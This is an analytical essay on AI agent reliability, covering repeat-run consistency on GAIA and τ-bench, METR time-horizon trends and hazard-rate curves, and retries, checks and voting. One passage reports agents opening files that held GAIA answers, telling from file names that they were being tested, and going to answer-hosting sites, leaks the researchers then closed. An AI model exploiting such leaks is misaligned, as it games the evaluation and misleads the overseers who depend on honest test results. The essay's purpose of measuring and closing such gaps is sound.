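This measure is 0 for an agent like B and 1 for an agent like A. On GAIA, the four most accurate agents score between roughly 0.64 and 0.77, and the other eleven between 0.29 and 0.71. On τ-bench, Haiku scores 0.45, GPT-5.2 scores 0.68 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.61. The best agents are a little more like A than the rest, but the scores overlap a lot and show no clear upward trend.

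An owner who picks a newer model gets successes that repeat far more often, but Rabanser and colleagues are right that steadiness has improved little once accuracy is accounted for. How much this matters depends on the job. If accuracy on it is heading for 99%, the owner can ignore ρ, but if accuracy has stalled at 70%, ρ determines whether a fixed list of safe tasks exists.

### Comparing the two slopes

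The study's main chart plots accuracy and reliability side by side against release date, and the accuracy line is steeper. Both scales run from 0 to 1, but they measure different kinds of things, so equal distances on them may not represent equal progress.

From Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 54 points and reliability by 15, but reliability had less room to rise. Accuracy started near the bottom of its scale, while reliability started at 0.69 for the weakest agent, largely because robustness was already at 0.92. Reliability could therefore rise by at most 31 points. The gap to a perfect score shrank by 65% for accuracy and 48% for reliability, so reliability still lags by this measure, but by much less than it does in points.

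Accuracy and reliability can both be measured by failure rates, accuracy by how often a model fails a task and reliability by how often it fails one it has just solved. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 fails 74% less often than Haiku did. It fails 8% of the time on tasks it has just solved, compared with 44% for Haiku, an 82% reduction. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy improved more, as failures fell by 48% and failed repeats by 37%. By this measure, accuracy and reliability have improved at about the same pace, to within the considerable noise in the data.

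The τ-bench figures are noisy because they come from only 26 tasks, each run three times. Outcome consistency depends on how many tasks had mixed results, which was seven for Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. The rise from 0.76 to 0.83 over two years is therefore a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. GAIA has 165 questions and gives a firmer estimate. The paper reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, but this depends on which predecessor is used, since GPT-5.5's overall reliability score was 0.79 against 0.72 for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning.

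### Two tests, one scaffold each

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. A single counterexample is enough to show that accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability, but two benchmarks whose results differed are not enough to show how fast reliability grows in general. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's short list of permitted actions keeps a misunderstanding from spreading, whereas on the open web an agent that reads a question slightly differently may follow an entirely different search. If so, the GAIA result is more worrying for office work, which is rarely as constrained as processing refunds.

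The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold and say that others could give quite different results. They plan to repeat the tests with Claude Code and Codex, which are closer to what people use. Two of their settings could make newer models look less consistent than they are. They turned off sampling randomness for ordinary models such as Haiku, but reasoning models such as Claude Opus 4.7 don't allow this, so those ran at their default settings with randomness on. They also stopped GAIA attempts after ten minutes. The Claude and Gemini models worked longer on hard questions, so they might finish in time on one run and not on the next just because the server was busy.

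Princeton University researchers found leaks in GAIA as well: agents could open a file containing the correct answer, could tell from file names that they were taking GAIA, and in many cases went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The team blocked all three routes for the final version. It also repaired tools that had made agents fail every question with an Excel attachment, because failing those questions every time would have been scored as perfect consistency.

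### Other tests that repeat each task

A few benchmarks avoid most of these problems by directly reporting pass^k, which counts only successes, so a model that fails consistently gets no credit. *AI's Reliability Gap* collected three of these benchmarks in June 2026.

In τ-bench Banking, an agent handles customer support for a financial company and has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.5 led, passing about 37% of tasks on one attempt and 21% on all four. CAR-bench tests voice assistants in cars, which have to notice when a request is ambiguous or the car lacks the feature the driver wants. Its leader, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 58% of tasks on all three attempts, so its accuracy was between 58% and 83%. TaxBench uses questions and documents from real tax work, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% on one attempt and 29% on all five.

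The table compares the results that report both figures with two discussed earlier: GPT-4o's on the original τ-bench shop tasks in 2024, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in Lia and Roy Dipta's undisturbed phone and office apps. The last column shows what an agent like B would score at the same accuracy.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Every attempt | Agent like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (of 8) | 2% |
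| τ-bench Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37% | 21% (of 4) | 2% |
| TaxBench | GPT-5.5 Pro | 78% | 29% (of 5) | 29% |
| Phone and office apps | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 87% (of 4) | 73% |

TaxBench's 29% equals 78% raised to the fifth power. If the figure was measured, it would mean that GPT-5.5 Pro has the same chance of success on every tax question, easy or hard, and no other test here shows anything close to that. It seems more likely that somebody calculated the figure from the accuracy instead of counting repeated runs. In that case it doesn't measure consistency, and the agent's real pass^5 could be anything up to 78%. Until it is clear how the figure was produced, TaxBench shouldn't count as evidence that a 78% accurate agent fails at least one of five attempts on most tasks.

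The banking result is sounder but still discouraging. GPT-5.5 completes 37% of the tasks on a first attempt, and only 21% on all four of four attempts (pass^4). Either figure is too low for a bank to let it run alone. Low accuracy is a larger problem than inconsistency, because making the model perfectly consistent at its present accuracy would raise pass^4 only to 37%.

These four rows don't show a trend, because the tasks and the number of attempts differ. Measuring a trend would require testing old and new models on the same tasks. The newest repeated-run result so far, GPT-6 Astra's on ShellBench, doesn't show a trend either, because there is no 2024 model to compare it to.

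### Do larger models vary more?

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. If larger models are less consistent, scaling up would work against reliability, and waiting for better models would be a poor plan.

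Consistent failure could produce the same pattern. Smaller models solve fewer tasks, and every task they never solve counts as perfectly consistent. Haiku's 0.84 on GAIA came from getting nearly everything wrong. The study also sorts models by product tier, such as "efficient" and "frontier", which is only a rough guide to size, and models in different tiers also differ in age and training.

The explanation about multiple solutions can be checked more directly, because the study compares the agents' actions only across successful runs, so consistent failures don't affect the comparison. If larger models took more varied routes, GPT-5.5's actions should be less alike than Haiku's. On τ-bench they were more alike, scoring 0.88 against 0.76 for the mix of actions and 0.82 against 0.61 for their order. On GAIA they were less alike, but the differences were smaller, at 0.71 against 0.78 and 0.53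 against 0.55. Haiku solved so few GAIA questions that its successes were probably the simplest ones, which leave less room for different routes. One pair of models isn't enough to rule out the explanation, but these results give it little support.

Lia and Roy Dipta's results are also evidence against the idea that stronger models are less consistent. The number of tasks Sol passed on all four attempts was about 94% of the number it passed on a single attempt. For the much weaker Qwen3.5 122B, the figure was about 25%.

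A better explanation may be that inconsistency shifts to harder tasks as models improve. Any model can solve some tasks every time, can't solve others, and gets mixed results on those in between. This would explain why, for most models, consistency on GAIA either rose or fell steadily from easy to hard questions, although the researchers had expected the medium questions to give the most mixed results. A weak model's mixed results would come mainly on the easy questions, and a strong model's on the hard ones. On a fixed set of tasks, a model that improves enough eventually looks dependable, but the same model looks erratic on a new, harder set.

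To test whether model size itself adds variation, researchers would need to compare models from one family that differ only in size, using the same sampling settings and tasks that the models solve equally often. Rabanser and colleagues say that their own finding doesn't separate the effects of size, training data and scaffold, and they call for studies that control for all three.

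## Do longer task horizons bring high reliability with them?

If inconsistency shifts to harder tasks as models improve, models should become reliable at increasingly long tasks. The best-known evidence comes from METR's time horizons. According to Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the length of software task that a leading model completes half the time rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But someone who wants to leave an agent alone all day needs to know which tasks it completes 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, so claims about it depend on which curve people use to extrapolate from the 50% and 80% results.

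### From tasks to hours

Researchers at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first find out how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times it uses estimates. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the logarithm of a task's length into a chance of success:

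$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*), so if *b* is 1, it is a quarter of *h*.

A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people whom METR times are new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

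In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The table shows 50% horizons on the larger suite. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the rest come from METR (2026). METR has since corrected an error in its curve fitting, so its current values differ slightly.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
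| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Since 2019, the leading horizon has doubled about every 196 days. It doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. On METR's old task suite, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. Changing the suite alone raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 to 214 minutes.

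The intervals are wide at the top because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

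### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and no variation moved the doubling time by more than 10%. But if all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the reanalysis couldn't test and that might affect the doubling time too.

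In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin rejects the measure more completely. He argues that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased, so the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. ErnestScribbler's results partly answer the complaint about the testers, at least for the growth rate, but not the complaint about the tasks, which METR largely accepts. A program scores every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties is a particular problem for measuring reliability, because an agent can make mistakes and still pass.

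Equal multiples on the chart may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) allows a curved relation between human time and difficulty for AI, rather than assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

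### The 80% series

In its original paper, METR found that task horizons doubled at almost the same rate at 80% success (every 213 days) as at 50% (every 212 days). METR therefore expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. But models released in 2025 didn't improve equally at both levels. The table uses the old suite. The GPT-5 and o3 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, and the others are METR's.

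| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

In nine months, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon did not quite double. If those rates had continued, the 50% horizon would have doubled every four months and the 80% horizon every ten or eleven. A reader of this table at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that reliability was falling behind.

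The lag didn't last. Early in 2026 METR's best 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours on METR's 80% chart, 16 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours, that is also about 16 times Sonnet's. However, the two models were measured on different task suites, and Mythos Preview's 50% horizon could be well above 16 hours. Still, 80% horizons look roughly on trend over the longer period, having grown slowly in 2025 and quickly afterwards.

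A commenter on tdo's post noted that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had the leading model reaching a four-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. The commenter doubted that any model that year would have eight times GPT-5's horizon. None did, but on Naam's reading, Mythos Preview reached four hours only a few months after the forecast date.

### An average over different tasks

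An agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes succeeds in about 80% of its attempts across many different tasks of that length. It won't necessarily succeed in 80% of repeats of a particular 27-minute task. The agent could be steady on each task, like Agent A, or erratic on all of them, like Agent B.

METR found that GPT-5's success depends partly on the task and partly on chance. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%, but once it has completed a task, it has an 83% chance of completing the same task again.

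Opus 4.6 reliably solves a smaller share of the longest tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably, so more consistency would help with ten. It seems to lack the capability for the five it never solved, though a few more attempts might have produced a success. In this small sample, unreliability affected more of the long tasks than lack of capability did.

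### A half-life for agents

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, measured in human time. If the rate is λ per minute, the chance of surviving *t* minutes is e^(−λ*t*). The agent reaches 50% at *h* minutes, so λ must equal ln 2 divided by *h*, and

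$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-t\ln 2/h} = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the horizon for any other success rate *p*, solve the equation for *t*:

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
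|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute |

In this model, longer horizons do bring high reliability, but with a fixed delay for each level of reliability. If all horizons double every seven months, Ord estimates that agents will reach an 80% success rate on tasks of any given length about a year after they reach 50%, 99% about four years after they reach 50%, and 99.9% about six years after. Each further nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes two more years.

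Ord thought the good fit was a clue to why agents fail. A long task may consist of many smaller ones that all have to go right, and agents may be poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. In METR's data, people had a 50% success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half. If their hazard were constant, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

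### When the hazard falls

The model was already in some trouble with METR's 80% figures. A constant hazard predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter and for the leading model of early 2026 about a tenth. Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number, *k*, to Ord's formula:

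$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a part that wears out, and when *k* is below 1, the hazard falls. Hamilton found that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord, who proposed the original theory, accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Values of *k* cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for people.

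Ord's first model gives an agent a 99% chance of success on a task 1/69 as long as its 50% horizon. The second model, with *k* at 0.6, gives about 95%, so the agent fails five times as often, and its 99% horizon shrinks to about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the first model predicts 6% success and the second 20%. Agents are therefore better at very long tasks than Ord had thought and worse at short ones, which is bad news for anyone who needs very high reliability.

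Hamilton's results are encouraging, though, about the growth of these horizons. The value of *k* has changed little over the years, and models have improved because the hazard has fallen by the same factor at every length. If that continues, 99% horizons will grow at the same percentage rate as 50% horizons, but from a much lower starting point.

Hamilton's curves are fitted to the final results of tasks of different lengths. These results don't record when in a run an agent went wrong, so they don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task never changed.

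Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's overall 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes. A Weibull curve through those points has a *k* of about 0.73, which looks like a falling hazard. The agent completes 25% of ten-hour tasks, almost all of them easy ones. With a single constant hazard and the same 50% horizon, it would complete about 1%. Most failures on short tasks come from the hard half, and the overall 99% horizon is about 50 seconds.

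An owner who could tell the two kinds of task apart in advance would get a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes on the easy tasks and 26 seconds on the hard ones. The horizon on the easy tasks would be ten times that of the unsorted mix, with no change to the agent. If the hazard instead fell during each run, sorting wouldn't help. METR found that GPT-5 always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others, which suggests that a mix of easy and hard tasks explains at least part of the curve.

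### Claude Opus 4.5's missing 99% horizon

Estimates of a model's 99% horizon depend heavily on the choice of curve, as Claude Opus 4.5's results show. Its horizons on the old suite were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. If the hazard is constant, the 50% figure implies a 99% horizon of 289 ÷ 69, or 4.2 minutes. But the same assumption implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value, so it can't hold for this model.

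Both the Weibull and the logistic curve have two adjustable numbers, so each can pass through both points. For the Weibull, *k* has to satisfy

$$\left(\frac{289}{27}\right)^{k}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8}=3.11 \qquad\text{so}\qquad k\approx 0.48$$

The 99% horizon is then 289 minutes divided by 69^(1/0.48), or about two and a half seconds. With the logistic curve, *b* ≈ 0.58 and the horizon is about seven seconds. The next table repeats each calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier.

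| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard from the 50% figure | 51 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| Constant hazard from the 80% figure | 41 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Logistic curve through both figures | 38 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve through both figures | 21 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The 99% horizon either grew fivefold in nine months or fell by more than 80%, depending on the method. The newer and much stronger model is unlikely to be worse at tasks that take a person ten seconds, so these estimates probably magnify noise. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 85% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%, its *k* would have been close to the usual 0.6 and its 99% horizon about 15 seconds, six times the Weibull figure in the table.

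Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a human-like *k* because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was ordinary, but the fit to all its results gave a *k* close to that of other agents. He was "pretty puzzled" and suspected that the data for any single model are too noisy to explain. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits slightly better overall than the Weibull but can put the 99% horizon 20 times higher. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

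Fithian's flat stretch is another reason to doubt the four-minute figure. If Opus 4.5 succeeds on 80% of 27-minute tasks, and two-minute tasks are hardly easier for an AI, then its success rate on two-minute tasks must be well below 99%, and its 99% horizon must be shorter than two minutes. The flat stretch also makes the 80% figures for 2025 less precise than they look, because all four fall inside it, where a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

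### What the curve does to a forecast

These differences matter most to people who use the trend to predict when agents will work reliably. Suppose someone wants to predict when an agent will complete eight-hour software tasks 99% of the time, starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026. The calculation below assumes that every horizon keeps doubling together, at either the rate METR measured since 2024 or the rate it measured since 2019.

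| Curve | 50% horizon needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 550 hours | mid-2027 | early 2029 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 9,300 hours | mid-2028 | spring 2031 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.48 | 56,000 hours | early 2029 | summer 2032 |

The dates span five years, and the choice of curve contributes as much to that spread as the growth rate does. The forecasts also extrapolate far beyond METR's 2026 chart, which is reliable only up to 16 hours. A 56,000-hour horizon is 28 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. The simple half-life rule leaves out the falling hazard, so a forecaster who uses it will expect dependable agents at least a year too early.

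Marcus made a related point when the Mythos Preview result appeared in May. He wrote that METR's tasks left "plenty of headroom" for anyone who demanded 80% or 95% success, and that without data at 95% or 99% nobody could know that those curves would keep rising. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and that one broken task could distort the result. Marcus is right about the missing data, but the steady *k* in Hamilton's fits gives some reason to expect the curves to keep rising together.

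### How step accuracy becomes task length

All of these curves describe results without showing what happens inside a task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, approached the problem from the other end, starting with the single step. By the simple rule of compounding errors, an agent that gets each step right with probability *s* can complete this many steps half the time:

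$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln s}$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 34 steps without a mistake. At 99% it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5% it is 138. Each improvement doubles the task length, but on a test of single steps the second is half the size of the first, so progress appears to slow. This is the illusion in the title of "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns", and it means that flat scores on short tests are compatible with exponential growth in METR's horizons.

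By this account, longer horizons reflect greater reliability at each step. METR's researchers reached a similar view. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes agents as struggling more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes longer horizons mainly to agents being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. So people who cite the METR chart as proof of rising capability and people who ask for reliability instead are partly talking about the same improvement.

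To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn the model received some words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Small models could do a single turn almost perfectly, but larger ones kept the total right for many more turns, so a one-turn test would not have shown most of the benefit of size.

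The models also became less accurate as a run went on, and longer text was not the only cause. The researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and found that more errors there led to more errors on a later turn. A language model continues the text it is given, so a record full of mistakes seems to make further mistakes more likely. Larger models had this weakness too, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it.

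If each error makes further errors more likely, the hazard should rise during a run, but Hamilton's curves suggest that it falls. The two findings are compatible. If the first mistake fails a task, later mistakes don't change its score, so this effect can't show up in a success rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also hide a hazard that rises within each task. The effect matters in work where mistakes can be repaired. An agent that has left one wrong figure in a spreadsheet is then more likely to add others, when its owner needs it to notice the first.

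### OpenAI's own research tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so even a rough record of real work is valuable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks from the company's researchers on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

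Naam, a technology writer, argues from such figures that the benchmark trend is badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Using today's models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, he estimates that METR's chart would predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies, so the gap is widening.

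OpenAI's two headline ranges allow a rough check. If each range is placed at its geometric midpoint, a logistic curve through the two points gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, since he had more data and adjusted it for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. The 80% values are also weak evidence on their own because they are far shorter than the shortest task in the calculation. But as in METR's 2025 models, the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon.

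Much of the 33-fold gap in levels could come from the way people measure time. METR's contractors are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. In that case, 16 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time would be nearly three hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink to about threefold. Naam is right that the gaps are larger than tenfold, but the remaining factor of three is not far outside the errors in the horizon estimates. His benchmark figures are also predictions from another index, because METR's old suite couldn't test models that strong.

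The slow growth is harder to explain away, but a change in the tasks could account for some of it. As the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If an earlier agent had succeeded on 70% of the monitoring tasks and 15% of the coding tasks, with equal numbers of each, its average would have been 42.5%. If researchers then gave the better agent four coding tasks for every monitoring task, its average would be about 36%, even though it had improved at both.

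A changing mix of tasks could affect the 80% horizon in particular. If researchers begin to delegate difficult jobs along with the easy ones, the success rate falls most on short tasks that used to be nearly certain, and the curve flattens as in the example of easy and hard half-lives. OpenAI's agents could then have become more dependable at every kind of task they were already doing in March while their 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of real work, but it is much weaker as a measure of how fast reliability is growing.

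### Are high-reliability horizons keeping pace?

On METR's software tasks, reliability at the 80% level is roughly keeping pace with longer task horizons. It fell behind during 2025 but, if Naam has read the chart correctly, had caught up by the spring of 2026. In OpenAI's research, reliability seems to be falling behind, although a change in what people ask of the agents could explain that.

Nobody knows whether 99% horizons are growing as fast as horizons at lower success rates. The best argument that they are is that the curve relating success rate to task length has kept nearly the same shape across models, which would make every horizon grow at the same rate. Even then, the 99% horizon would be short, probably a minute or less for a model like Opus 4.5, and people who automate work need to know the length as well as the growth rate. Measuring it directly would also be expensive. To show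 with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds on at least 99% of tasks of a given length, a tester would need to see it complete about 300 different tasks of that length without a failure. METR's whole suite had 228 tasks in January 2026, with lengths from seconds to days.

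## Can reliable systems be built from unreliable models, and at what cost?

If several unreliable runs can be combined into one reliable result, an owner who needs 99% reliability doesn't have to wait for a model with a long 99% horizon. Organisations already get reliable results from fallible people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this point in the comments on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023). He was replying to Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, who had argued that AI systems were too undependable to deceive people without getting caught. Karnofsky wrote that humans are quite unreliable too, but reach high reliability by putting in more effort where it matters, consulting each other, catching each other's mistakes and following procedures. He thought AI systems could do the same.

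Barak agreed that systems would probably learn to spend more effort on medical advice than on a joke, but he questioned how many resources the extra reliability would take. He had argued in 2023 that adding nines of reliability by scaling up a neural network takes far more resources than adding them to an ordinary program by voting, and he knew of no method that added them efficiently to language models.

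### Retrying until a check passes

The simplest method is to let an agent try again until a check accepts its work. Suppose it gets a task right with probability *p*, and the check accepts every correct result but also a fraction *b* of the wrong ones. An accepted result is then right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$$

The number of retries doesn't appear in the formula. Retrying gets the owner an accepted result, but the quality of the check limits how far the owner can trust it.

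| Agent's success rate | Accepted results that are right, if the check passes 5% of errors | If it passes 0.1% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |

A check that cuts a good agent's error rate more than tenfold is of little use with a weak agent, because most of the work it accepts from the weak agent is wrong. If the agent can't do the task at all, everything the check accepts is wrong, and more retries raise the chance that it accepts a wrong answer. Retrying is therefore safest on tasks the agent already does well, where it is least needed, unless the check is nearly perfect, as it is for formal proofs.

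Often the only inexpensive way to check a language model's output is to use another language model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions to grade other models' answers. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, because they marked a wrong answer correct whenever they had chosen it too. A judge that passes only 5% of errors on average may still pass nearly all the errors it would have made itself.

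### Voting

Voting needs no check. Five independent runs that are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority with probability

$$0.9^5+5(0.9^4)(0.1)+10(0.9^3)(0.1^2)=99.1\%$$

Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose an agent is still right 90% of the time overall, but every copy of it fails on the same 5% of tasks. Each copy is then right about 94.7% of the time on the other 95%.

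| Votes | All errors independent | 5% of tasks defeat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 11 | 99.97% | just under 95% |

With shared failures, the first two extra votes buy most of the available improvement, and no number of votes gets past 95%.

Adding votes makes the result more likely to match the answer the model gives most often. With enough votes, the system will almost always succeed if that answer is right and almost always fail if it is wrong. Voting would therefore make Agent B nearly perfect, but it would not help with the 20 tasks that Agent A always fails.

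Voting also works only if the answers can be compared. A program can count votes for "$412.50", but five good memos will all be worded differently, so somebody has to decide which of them agree.

### How often models make the same mistake

Asking models from different companies may not give an owner independent errors. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

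Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes. Pairs of accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. This is a problem for combining the best models from several companies, because their remaining errors look most alike.

But these numbers probably overstate the problem. Exam writers make some wrong options tempting, so two unrelated people who both answered wrongly would also agree more than a third of the time. Faulty answer keys inflate the agreement further, particularly among good models, which will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on six others, but flawed questions caused some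 of this agreement. Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where two models were both wrong, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on how often that happens.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time.

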